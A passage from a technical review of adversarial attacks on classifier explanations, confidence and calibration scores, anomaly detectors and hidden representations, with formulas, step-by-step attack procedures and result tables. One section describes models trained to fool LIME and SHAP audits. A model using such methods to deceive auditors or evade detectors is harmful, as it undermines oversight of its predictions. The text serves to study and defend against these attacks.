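and the input is (1, 1). A small change to either number leaves the score at 1, or lowers the sum from 2 to a value still above 1, so both slopes are zero. The map gives neither input any importance, although the score would be 0 without them.

Integrated gradients, introduced earlier, avoids this problem. With M points on the line from a reference input x̄, such as an average image, to x, its formula is

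φ(x)ⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) · (1/M) Σₖ ∂S/∂xⱼ, with the k-th slope taken at x̄ + (k/M)(x − x̄)

In the example, with (0, 0) as the reference, both slopes are 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Each input therefore receives 0.5.

DeepLIFT also uses a reference, but it needs only one run of the network on x̄ and one on x. It records the difference Δa in each unit's activation between the two runs. It then starts from the change in the score and passes this "relevance" R backwards, layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to the change in j's input:

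Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · wⱼᵢ Δaᵢ / (Σₘ wⱼₘ Δaₘ)

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j. In the example, the two inputs contribute equally, so DeepLIFT also gives each 0.5. For all three methods, Ghorbani and colleagues took the magnitude of each entry and rescaled the map so its entries add up to one.

For influence functions, the score of a training example zᵢ for a test example z, with loss L and network weights θ, is

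I(zᵢ, z) = −∇θL(z)ᵀ · Hθ⁻¹ · ∇θL(zᵢ)

Hθ is the Hessian of the average training loss with respect to the weights. The product −Hθ⁻¹ ∇θL(zᵢ) estimates how the trained weights would shift if zᵢ counted slightly more in training. Multiplying this by ∇θL(z) gives the resulting change in the loss on the test example, estimated without retraining the network.

### Attacks on attribution maps

Ghorbani and colleagues sampled 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and explained the predictions of a small classifier called SqueezeNet. They measured ε in 8-bit brightness steps, so ε = 8 lets each pixel value change by up to 8 out of 255.

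The experiments used the 300-step search described earlier with two objectives. One was to lower the combined importance of the k pixels that originally scored highest. The other was to move the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by importance, as far as possible.

Even random sign perturbations at ε = 8 left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels still in the top 1,000, for all three methods. The deliberate attacks were far more effective and changed the maps significantly at ε = 2. Integrated gradients was the most robust to both random and deliberate changes.

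The search required the labels to stay the same, so the unchanged labels are not a finding. The researchers also report that the attacks did not significantly change the network's confidence, which the search did not require. In their main illustrations, confidence rose.

A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 20 of their top 1,000, and an overlap of 30% is fifteen times what chance would produce. The overlap measure is also strict, because it can fall sharply if important pixels are replaced by their immediate neighbours, even though a viewer would see the same region highlighted. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) repeats a warning that overlap and rank correlation can penalise changes in a map unfairly. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) adds cosine similarity, which compares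 the full lists of scores and is less sensitive to swaps between pixels with nearly equal scores.

The random-sign result is therefore good evidence against relying on individual pixels, which is how Ghorbani and colleagues interpret it, but weaker evidence that the highlighted region moves. The centre-of-mass attack is more relevant to that question. It scored about the same as the other attack on overlap and rank correlation but moved the centre further, and the researchers found that this movement best matched the change people saw.

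They also ran an attack that moves the focus of the map to a chosen region. In a photograph that SqueezeNet correctly labelled "trailer truck", a change with ε = 8 shifted the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck. They report no average for this attack because each image needs its own target region.

### Searching a network made of flat pieces

These searches need the gradient of the change in the map, which for a gradient-based map involves second derivatives of the score. In a ReLU network, those derivatives are zero between the kinks, so the attacker can't use them to find where the map will jump.

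Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus during the search, then tested the altered image on the original ReLU network, as did Dombrowski and colleagues. Softplus spreads each jump over a range of inputs, so the search has a slope to follow. If β is too small, the softplus network's maps look different from the ReLU network's, but if it is very large, the curvature is again concentrated in narrow bands that the search may miss. Dombrowski and colleagues usually raised β from 10 to 100 during the search, which helped slightly. For DenseNet-121, another image classifier, they used 30 to 300 because smaller values produced maps that did not resemble the originals.

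The final test on the ReLU network ensures that an attack is not counted as a success if it works only on the stand-in. A defender who attacks the ReLU network directly could wrongly conclude that its explanation map is robust, because the search would have no gradient to follow and would leave the map unchanged.

### Do explanations and predictions change in the same direction?

In the one-unit model from the theory, the input change that alters the raw gradient fastest also alters the score fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether this holds in a larger network, which used softplus and was 73% accurate. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they computed the angle between the direction that changes the explanation fastest and the direction that changes the score fastest. They repeated the measurement for influence functions on 200 flower photographs.

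They present the angles as histograms and conclude that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal, meaning their directions are at right angles. This contradicts the one-unit model, which predicts an angle of zero. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size are typically within about one degree of a right angle, so the result is not evidence of any special arrangement inside the network.

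A defence that only flattens the score's steepest direction may therefore leave explanations exposed.

### Attacks on influence functions

To test influence functions, Ghorbani and colleagues used Inception v3, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. They trained only its last layer, using 1,000 images, to distinguish roses from sunflowers. The resulting model reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images.

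The attack takes a single step. In the influence formula, Hθ⁻¹ ∇θL(zᵢ) does not depend on the test image, so the attacker can compute it once and treat it as a constant. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the remaining factor with respect to the test image's pixels. The researchers combined these gradients for the three most influential training images, took the signs, and moved every pixel by ε to reduce those images' influence.

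At ε = 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. Influence scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated across the training set. Random sign perturbations had a much smaller effect, leaving a rank correlation of about 0.8 at ε ≈ 10. In one example, the network became more confident in its correct label of "sunflower", while the training images given as the explanation changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

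Higher confidence cannot account for the new ranking. When only the last layer is trainable, the formula's gradient ∇θL(z) is the prediction error multiplied by h, the hidden representation that feeds the layer. With two classes and a fixed label, changing the size of the error multiplies every training image's influence by the same positive number. The order therefore changes only if the direction of h changes, so this attack on the explanation must also change the hidden representation.

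### Steering an explanation to a chosen target

Dombrowski and colleagues aimed for a complete target map instead of merely damaging the original, while keeping the outputs nearly fixed.

They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with 100 runs per method. Besides the simple gradient and integrated gradients, they used:

- gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the value of its pixel
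- guided backpropagation, which sets negative components of the gradient to zero as it passes backwards through the ReLU units
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides relevance among a unit's inputs much as DeepLIFT does, but in its main rule uses activations and positive weights instead of differences from a reference
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data before passing the signal backwards

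In each run, they picked two images at random and altered one until its explanation map resembled the other's. In one example, a photograph of a dog receives the explanation map of a photograph of a cat. In another, the map shows a written message that the explanation was manipulated.

The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. The label never changed, and the median Euclidean length of the change in the vector of class probabilities was about 10⁻³. In a typical run, then, no class probability moved by more than about 0.001, which is too little to justify a new explanation. The attack gave comparable results for the simple gradient on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, this time with the raw scores held approximately fixed. It also worked against layer-wise relevance propagation on CIFAR-10.

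The search kept pixels within their valid range but did not cap the change to each pixel, so these results do not show what an attacker can achieve at a particular ε. The researchers measured how similar the two images were only after the search. The search also required the network's weights, usually took well over a thousand steps, and was less successful against smoothed explanations.

A targeted map is more dangerous than a noisy one because it can look like an ordinary explanation. A viewer might notice the outline of a cat on a picture of a dog, but would have more trouble noticing that a map highlights a plausible but irrelevant part of a tissue sample. The original explanation may still be partly recoverable. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* describes using directions inside the network to separate a manipulated explanation into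 its original and adversarial components.

### Altering the examples that define a concept

Some explanations use concepts such as "striped" instead of pixels. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, starts from pictures that show the concept and random pictures that do not. It trains a linear classifier to separate their hidden representations at one layer. The result is a probe, and the direction v perpendicular to its boundary stands for the concept. For an image with hidden representation h, the sensitivity of the score for class k to the concept is

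∇ₕSₖ · v

Averaging this over the images that the network labels "zebra" gives a score for the importance of stripes to that class.

Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Brittle Interpretations*, attacked the pictures that define the concept of stripes, without changing the network or the zebra images. They calculated the average hidden representation of 1,000 unrelated images, then altered each of 35 pictures of striped textures, by at most 4/255 per pixel, to move its hidden representation towards that average. A probe trained on the altered pictures learns a direction that is less related to stripes.

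The results for four layers of InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, are mixed. The table compares the attack with random noise and gives 95% confidence intervals over 20 sets of random pictures.

| Layer | Original score | Fall after random noise | Fall after an attack on that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.63 | 0.01 ± 0.14 | 0.07 ± 0.15 |
| mixed3b | 0.80 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.13 |
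| mixed4a | 0.45 | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.07 ± 0.15 |
| mixed4b | 0.52 | 0.02 ± 0.20 | 0.29 ± 0.10 |

The attack clearly lowered the score in only two layers, mixed3b and mixed4b, and noise caused much of the same drop in mixed3b. The attack clearly outperformed noise only in mixed4b, where the average score was still 0.23, so stripes still appeared to matter. These averages do not fully support Brown and Kvinge's claim that the attack can make stripes appear unimportant to classifying zebras. They report a more consistent effect for the concept "honeycombed", where an attack designed for mixed4b affected all four layers.

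The same altered pictures had a larger effect on faceted feature visualisation. This method generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit while steering the image towards a concept. Brown and Kvinge compared the generated images for 1,760 units using a standard distance between sets of images. Two runs with unaltered striped pictures differed by 0.26, whereas the attacked run differed from them by 1.39 and 1.34. Random noise in the concept pictures also affected the results, so an unlucky choice of pictures could distort them without an attacker.

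The attacker must be able to edit the concept pictures but doesn't need the exact network. Pictures altered for InceptionV1 significantly lowered TCAV scores in the first block of ResNet-18, which has a different architecture. The effect was weaker in the third block, and the attack failed in the second and fourth.

### Altering the model

Other studies change the model itself. Brown and Kvinge cite Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), who manipulated a network's weights to produce misleading saliency maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes how Slack and colleagues deceived LIME and SHAP, which explain a prediction by querying the model on altered versions of the input. Many of these versions look unlike real data, so a model can make discriminatory predictions about real people but return predictions that appear unbiased for the queries. The attacker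 here trains or supplies the model rather than submitting an input. The deception can affect every later explanation, and no per-pixel budget limits it. Testing whether explanations are stable under small input changes does not protect against it, since a manipulated model could have very stable explanations. An auditor would have to examine the model's behaviour on real cases and control who can change its weights.

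### Is the map right and the network fragile?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the changed explanations to the network rather than to the methods they attacked. A saliency map measures how a score responds to infinitesimal changes at one input, so the maps before and after an attack can both be correct.

This reply works for the simple gradient, which is defined as a local slope, but it does not extend easily to every method. Guided backpropagation discards part of the gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation divides up a score according to a rule. Neither directly measures how the network responds to a small change, so neither can be defended on the grounds that it reports a slope correctly.

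Whether the reply helps a user depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer studying how the network behaves near one image gets the right answer from the gradient, and the change after an attack is useful information about the network. The doctor choosing where to take a biopsy needs an answer that holds for both images, because they show the same tissue. Knowing that each map shows the gradient correctly does not tell the doctor which region to examine.

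A correct slope can also mislead when nobody has attacked the input. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) at (1.01, 1.00), the gradient map gives x₂ no importance, but raising x₂ by 0.02 raises the output by 0.01. The slope is accurate only for increases in x₂ of up to 0.01. Users often want to know the effect of larger changes, such as removing part of an image.

Kiourti and colleagues argue that current tests count weaknesses in the network against explanation methods, because a small input change may produce a large change in the network's output. In one demonstration, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel caused the network to mislabel about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 caused it to mislabel 85%. Comparing explanation maps across such images would partly measure changes in the prediction.

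Their alternative measure averages the change in the map over inputs that are close to x and receive a similar score S for the predicted class:

average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂, over x̃ with |S(x) − S(x̃)| ≤ τ and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ

τ limits the change in the score, and ρ limits the change in the input. A separate image generator is trained for each original image to find inputs within these limits. The experiments apply the measure to handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays.

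The measure addresses a flaw in tests that ignore the output, but it does not fully separate the effects of the explanation method from those of the network. The gradient map in the max example reverses even though the output stays the same. Kiourti and colleagues also choose a large τ in their experiments, so keeping the same label is nearly the only requirement on the generated images. Because the measure is an average, a good result does not rule out a damaging change that the generator never produces. The attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues had already changed the maps while keeping the outputs almost fixed.

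### Stability and training: results from 2025 and 2026

If the network's slopes make its explanations unstable, training it differently might make them more stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) cites growing evidence that the quality of an explanation depends on the trained model as well as the explanation method. Adversarially trained networks, for example, often have sharper gradient maps with fewer important pixels.

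Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that a larger learning rate, which makes each update to the weights larger during training, can also help. Large updates would overshoot a narrow minimum, so training tends to settle where the loss curves gently as the weights change. The researchers prove that this also reduces the network's curvature with respect to the input, which makes gradient maps harder to change. The proof assumes that training is close to convergence and that a particular ratio of layer activations to their sensitivity does not fall as the learning rate rises.

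They tested the idea on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, using a small subset of ImageNet. Larger learning rates made gradient maps more robust while keeping accuracy competitive, with almost no extra computation. Penalising curvature directly gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long. They also found that the robustness of explanations depends heavily on training choices that papers rarely report. The 2017 figures for SqueezeNet, which come from one trained network, may therefore not hold for a current network, or even for SqueezeNet trained with different settings.

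The improvement often did not extend to attention maps, which are commonly used to explain transformers. An attention layer uses softmax to give each part of the input a positive weight, with the weights adding up to one. If a layer can put all its weight on one of two image patches, an attacker might move the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If the weights can never be more uneven than (0.6, 0.4), the largest possible move is 0.28. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that larger learning rates increase the attention layer's weight matrices, which allows attention to be more concentrated and therefore to move further.

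This argument puts an upper limit on how far attention can move but does not prove that a small pixel change can move it that far. Further evidence comes from the researchers' experiments, in which techniques that stabilised gradient maps did not reliably stabilise softmax attention maps and sometimes made them worse. When the researchers replaced softmax attention with a version whose weights need not add up to one, the benefit returned. They present this replacement as a test of their explanation, not as a finished remedy.

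*eXIAA* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for needing many steps and access to the model's weights, and claims that no popular feature attribution method is inherently safe from its own attack. This is consistent with the gains from better training, which makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

Stability alone does not make an explanation useful. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region. A method that highlighted the centre of every image would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the network. Kiourti and colleagues describe a separate test, fidelity, that can expose such a method. The tester replaces different sets of pixels with baseline values and checks whether the score falls most when the replaced pixels are those the map rated as highly important.

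## Experiments on confidence and anomaly scores

Attacks on softmax confidence can keep only the label fixed, unlike the attacks on explanations by Dombrowski and colleagues. With 1,000 classes, a prediction can keep its label at any confidence from just above 0.001 to 1.

### Where a confidence score comes from

Softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.94. If an attacker changes the scores to 2.1, 2 and 0, the first class still has the highest score, but its probability falls to 0.49.

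Other methods try to improve on a single softmax value. A deep ensemble averages the softmax probabilities of several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times on the same input, randomly switching off some units in each run. It then averages the probabilities and computes their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. SelectiveNet has a separate output, called the selector, which learns which inputs to accept or reject.

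Some of these scores could change even if every class probability stayed the same. One is the variance between runs, which some users of Monte Carlo dropout measure instead of the entropy of the average probabilities. Two runs that give the top class 0.8 and 0.8 have the same average as two that give it 1.0 and 0.6, but only the second pair has any variance. The entropy could not change, because it depends only on the averages. SelectiveNet's selector score could change too, because it is a separate output from the class probabilities.

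### The risk–coverage curve

In selective prediction, researchers evaluate a confidence score at every possible threshold for abstaining. They sort the predictions from most to least confident and compute the error rate among the top one, the top two, and so on. Plotting this error rate, called the selective risk, against the share of inputs accepted gives the risk–coverage curve, and the area under the curve is the mean selective risk.

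Suppose a classifier makes three predictions, two right and one wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest confidence, the selective risks are 0, 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 0.11. If the wrong one has the highest confidence, they are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, with a mean of 0.61, although the accuracy is still 2/3.

A random order gives an average area equal to the overall error rate, here 0.33. A larger area means the confidence score orders predictions worse than chance. For a large test set with error rate e, the worst order puts every wrong prediction first and gives an area of e(1 − ln e).

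### Reversing the order

Galil and El-Yaniv designed an attack to push the order towards this worst case. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence score with respect to the pixels, and keep only the signs.
2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises confidence.
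3. If the label has changed, halve ε and try again from the original image, up to 15 times. If the label still changes, leave the image alone.

The attack leaves every predicted label unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. It needs a smaller input change than an attack on the label, because it only has to change how predictions rank by confidence, not move them into another class.

For the black-box version, the researchers computed the gradients on ten ResNet50 networks. They tested five target networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns follow from each network's error rate.

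| Network | No attack | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 185.1 | 300.9 | 553.3 | 223 | 558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 236.9 | 317.8 | 624.8 | 282 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 66.8 | 209.8 | 359.7 | 521.6 | 229 | 566 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 207.8 | 298.2 | 572.3 | 265 | 617 |

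The attack left ResNet50's accuracy at 76.01%, but at ε = 0.005 its confidence score ranked predictions much worse than a random order would. ResNet50 was the most favourable case for a black-box attacker, since the ten stand-in networks had the same design as the target. The other four networks' confidence scores became much less useful at this ε but still did slightly better than a random order. At ε = 0.05, all five did worse than a random order.

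When the attacker had access to the weights, the attack came close to the theoretical worst case. Almost all of the most confident 20% of EfficientNetB0's predictions were wrong. The paper's introduction describes this result more mildly, but the area was 553 out of a possible 558.

A smaller change can sometimes do more harm than a larger one. When VGG16 accepted more than 60% of images, the black-box attack with ε = 0.005 caused more errors than the one with ε = 0.05. The attack computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and a large step may move the image beyond the region where that gradient is a good approximation. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that taking many small steps would fix this.

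### Do better confidence scores resist?

Ensembles helped most when the budget was small. In the white-box tests with ε = 0.0005, the area reached 269 for a single ResNet50, compared with 177, 155 and 134 for ensembles of three, five and ten. At ε = 0.005 most of the benefit disappeared, and the area reached 511 even for the ensemble of ten. In the black-box tests at the same ε, the area for an ensemble of five rose from 63.8 to 279.1 when the attacker's networks were also ResNet50s, and to 182.1 when they had other designs.

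Monte Carlo dropout offered only slight protection. In the black-box attack with ε = 0.005, the area for MobileNetV2 was 212.6 with 30 dropout runs and 236.9 with plain softmax. Using 10 runs instead of 30 made almost no difference. With white-box access and the same ε, attacking the softmax value of a single run without dropout was more effective (622.9) than attacking the entropy directly (587.6).

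The researchers also attacked SelectiveNet with white-box access, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. The VGG16 version accepted 77.8% of images and misclassified 0.67% of those. At ε = 0.005, attacking the selector raised the error rate among accepted images to 7.72%, and attacking the softmax score raised it to 8.29%. The softmax attack therefore got nearly all the misclassified images accepted, since the network was wrong on 6.46% of all images and the error rate among accepted images could not exceed 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%.

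### What the attacker needs

To know whether to raise or lower the model's confidence in each prediction, the attacker needs the true labels or a good substitute, such as the predictions of a more accurate model. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that some attackers need neither, because they don't care whether the predictions are correct. For example, someone who wants a lender to approve bad loans can raise confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

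The experiments also assume that the attacker can alter every input, but a loan applicant, for example, controls only one application. Raising the confidence of a single wrong approval may be enough for that applicant, but it barely changes the area under the curve.

The curve also doesn't show a rise in rejections that an operator might notice. It compares systems that accept the same share of inputs, so it implicitly resets the threshold after the attack. If a real system kept its threshold at 0.9 and the attack pushed confidence in most correct predictions below that, the system would suddenly reject far more cases than usual. An attacker could avoid this by raising confidence only on wrong predictions.

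The smallest budget, ε = 0.0005, is roughly an eighth of an 8-bit brightness step, so saving the altered image as an ordinary file would probably erase the change. An attacker would have to feed the unrounded pixel values directly into the network. A budget of 0.005 is slightly more than one step, although the attack often halved it to preserve the label.

### Calibration

The risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores. Many users also want the classifier to be calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Halving every confidence score of a calibrated classifier would leave the order unchanged, but the classifier would no longer be calibrated.

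The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by the number nᵦ of predictions in it:

ECE = Σᵦ (nᵦ / N) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tried to make this error as large as possible without changing labels. Their black-box attacker can see both the labels and the confidence scores. It makes a random change to the input, queries the network, and keeps the change only if the confidence moves in the intended direction and the label stays the same. Each attack could make up to 1,000 attempts with ε = 0.05, ten times the budget in the main ResNet50 result above.

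They attacked a ResNet-50 that was 88.1% accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using 500 test images:

| Attack | Calibration error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Lower every confidence | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Raise every confidence | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Lower it when right, raise it when wrong | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Move each to a random target | 0.558 | 0.514 |

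Lowering every confidence score does almost as much damage as the attack that uses the true labels. An attacker who does not know which predictions are correct can therefore still ruin calibration, though not necessarily the ranking.

The researchers proved that the calibration error can reach at most 1 − q/K for a classifier with accuracy q and K classes. It reaches this bound when every wrong prediction has confidence 1 and every right one has confidence 1/K. The bound here is 0.991, far above the 0.606 they achieved. They attribute the difference to the limited number of attempts, but the attack's objective probably matters as much. To lower confidence, the attack shrinks the gap between the two most likely classes and stops once the gap is below 0.01. If those two classes share nearly all the probability, confidence will be near 0.5. With correct predictions at 0.5 and wrong ones at 1,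 the calibration error would be about 0.56, close to the measured value.

Raising confidence had less effect because the network was already confident and usually right. On the same images, raising confidence improved the calibration of a vision transformer that had been underconfident, reducing its calibration error from 0.064 to 0.043. However, if wrong predictions also gained confidence, a confidence threshold may now accept them despite the better average calibration.

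Obadinma and colleagues also conclude that lowering confidence is easier than raising it. Starting from about 90%, it took a median of 6 queries to lower ResNet-50's confidence by 10 points and 31 to raise it by 10. But near 90%, raising the probability requires a larger change in the underlying scores than lowering it by the same amount. In a two-class problem, going from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the gap between the scores by 0.8, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 changes it by 2.4. Starting from about 80%, where the required score changes are closer in size, the median was 4 queries for the fall and 7 for the rise.

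The comparison can reverse when the attacker may change the predicted label. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) found it easier to make a network overconfident than underconfident. An ordinary attack on the label lowers accuracy and can also raise confidence in the wrong answer, and both effects make the network more overconfident.

Calibrating the network beforehand gave little protection. Temperature scaling, the standard method, divides all the scores by a constant chosen on ordinary data. It reduced ResNet-50's calibration error to 0.034, but the error rose to 0.643 after the attack.

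Detectors built to spot attacks on labels also worked less well against attacks on confidence. Each detector gives every image a suspicion score, and the researchers rated how well that score separates altered from unaltered images, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On CIFAR-100, three detectors rated 54, 71 and 90 against the black-box attack that lowers confidence, compared with 90, 100 and 100 against the ordinary version of the same attack. Detection was much better for white-box attacks on a set of traffic signs, where the same detectors rated between 89 and 95.

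Grad-CAM maps highlight the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. In a handful of images, these maps barely changed even though confidence changed by at least 10 points. Explanations can change while confidence stays the same, and these examples suggest that the reverse can also happen. An operator therefore can't assume that a stable explanation means a reliable confidence score.

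### Changing connections instead of pixels

*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended calibration attacks to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as bank accounts, using information from connected nodes. The attacker adds or removes connections to one node. A fraudster might make payments to trusted accounts to look more legitimate, or lower a fraud score from 99% to 60% so that automatic checks no longer act on it.

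The attack uses gradients to estimate how much each possible connection would alter the confidence. Because a single connection can change the label, it gives less weight to those likely to do so. It searches several altered graphs at once, and if one changes the label, it switches to an objective aimed at restoring the original label. To lower confidence, it makes all the probabilities more even instead of just closing the gap between the top two.

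In a comparison of methods, this attack lowered confidence by 0.36 and kept the label in all 100 cases. An adaptation of an earlier gradient attack lowered it by 0.29 and succeeded in 76 cases. Random changes to the node's connections lowered it by 0.24. Random changes work much better here than on pixels, probably because a random new connection tends to link the node to an unrelated class, and any such link lowers confidence.

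The attack's effect on calibration depended on the method used to calibrate the network. On PubMed, a graph of medical papers, the calibration error after temperature scaling was about 0.055 without the attack and 0.135 with it. The error under attack was much lower with DCGC, a method that reweights the graph's connections. It was 0.065 under the full attack, only slightly more than the 0.062 under a simple one. DCGC may be truly resistant, or the attack may be poorly suited to it.

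Attacks that raise confidence increased the calibration error in 13 of the 20 combinations of dataset and calibration method that Dang and colleagues report, reduced it in 6 and left it unchanged in one, although they describe these attacks as consistently effective. As with the vision transformer, raising an underconfident network's confidence can bring that confidence closer to the network's true accuracy.

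None of these experiments tested a language model. A language model's next-token probabilities are also softmax values, so they can change while the most likely token stays the same. That alone does not show how easily an attacker could change them by editing text.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks are highly confident on inputs far from their training data. This is a problem for people who use low confidence as an anomaly score, because they assume that a network will be unsure about inputs unlike any it has seen.

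Their proof uses the fact that these networks are piecewise linear. When almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx eventually enters one linear region and stays there, so each class score becomes a linear function of α. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, the gap between the top score and the others then grows without limit, and softmax confidence approaches 1. If the gap between two classes is 0.1α, for example, confidence is 0.52 at α = 1, 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100. Temperature scaling only delays this, because dividing the scores by 10 means that α must be ten times larger to reach the same confidence.

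This result concerns very large changes to the input, and it does not apply directly to images because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to assign equal confidence to every class on noise images, which they made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. An attacker could still find images near the noise, within ε = 0.3, that received high confidence. Although this budget is large, the altered images still had no structure resembling the training data, so they should have received low confidence.

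A network that has low confidence on an unfamiliar input may therefore still be highly confident on inputs close to it. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) reports that Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020) later computed upper limits on softmax confidence that hold for all inputs within such a neighbourhood.

### Attacks on anomaly scores

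Softmax has another weakness as an anomaly score, which is that it cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. A probability of 0.5 for each of two classes could mean either. Dirichlet-based models try to separate the two cases. Instead of probabilities, they output a positive number αₖ for each class, which acts like a count of the evidence for that class. With α₀ as the total, the probability of class k is

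pₖ = αₖ / α₀

Outputs αₖ of (9, 1) and (900, 100) both give class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the second pair represents a hundred times as much evidence. A low total suggests an unfamiliar input, so the total serves as an anomaly score. The probabilities depend only on the ratios between the αₖ, so an attacker could in principle change the total without changing any probability.

Kopetzki and colleagues limited only the Euclidean length of the input change, so the predicted labels may also have changed. Their attack targets differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is and is low when there is strong evidence for a prediction. The attacker either raises it on familiar images to make them look anomalous or lowers it on unfamiliar ones to make them look ordinary. For unfamiliar images, a change of label hardly matters, since none of the available labels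 is correct.

They trained four such models on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. They measured how well the score separated the two sets using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 for perfect separation. Without an attack, the area was between 80 and 83 for three of the models and 54 for the fourth. Changes of length 0.5 to the familiar images lowered it to between 17 and 29 for all four. Changing only the unfamiliar images lowered it to between 19 and 35. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 is a little over two brightness steps per value.

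The researchers also tested whether these anomaly scores could detect an ordinary attack on the label. They compared clean images with ones altered to change the predicted class. If the two groups are the same size, guessing gives an area of about 50. With the smallest changes, of length 0.1, the four models scored between 48 and 63. With the largest, of length 4, they scored between 31 and 43. The altered images therefore tended to look less anomalous than the originals, even though the attack did not target the anomaly score.

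There were exceptions. Two of the models, PostNet and DDNet, were better at detecting a weaker attack that takes only one step. On a table of motor measurements, PostNet detected the largest label attacks almost perfectly, with an area of 99. PostNet estimates how dense the training examples are around an input, which seems to work better on such tables than on images. It still detected smaller attacks on the same table poorly, with an area of only 37 for changes of length 0.5.

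## Experiments on hidden representations, structured outputs and running cost

Many systems use a network's hidden representation instead of its label. An image search engine, for example, can store the representation of every picture in its collection and return the pictures whose representations are closest to the query's. The published attacks on representations and on reconstructed images also change the network's answer. Some attacks on running cost leave the answer almost unchanged, so they are better evidence that another property can change independently of the prediction.

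### Matching another image's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started with two photographs, a source x and a guide g. They looked for a small change to the source that would give it nearly the same activations as the guide at a chosen layer k:

minimise ‖hₖ(x + δ) − hₖ(g)‖₂² over all δ
subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

They usually set ε to 10 brightness steps out of 255. At that limit the change was barely visible, and they never saw a trace of the guide in an altered photograph.

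Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet. The researchers divided the altered image's distance from the guide by the source's distance from the guide, both measured at the attacked layer. A ratio of 1 means the altered image is no closer to the guide than the source was, and 0 means it matches the guide exactly at that layer. The table gives average ratios, including some for a network with random weights.

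| Layer | Activations | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 25 | Random weights, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 (early) | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Norm2 (early) | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| FC7 (last hidden layer) | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The attack works much better at the last hidden layer, perhaps because a small change can grow as it passes through more layers. It also works on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and so cannot be responding to useful patterns in the data. The account by Ilyas and colleagues therefore cannot be the whole explanation here. Steepness present before training fits the result better.

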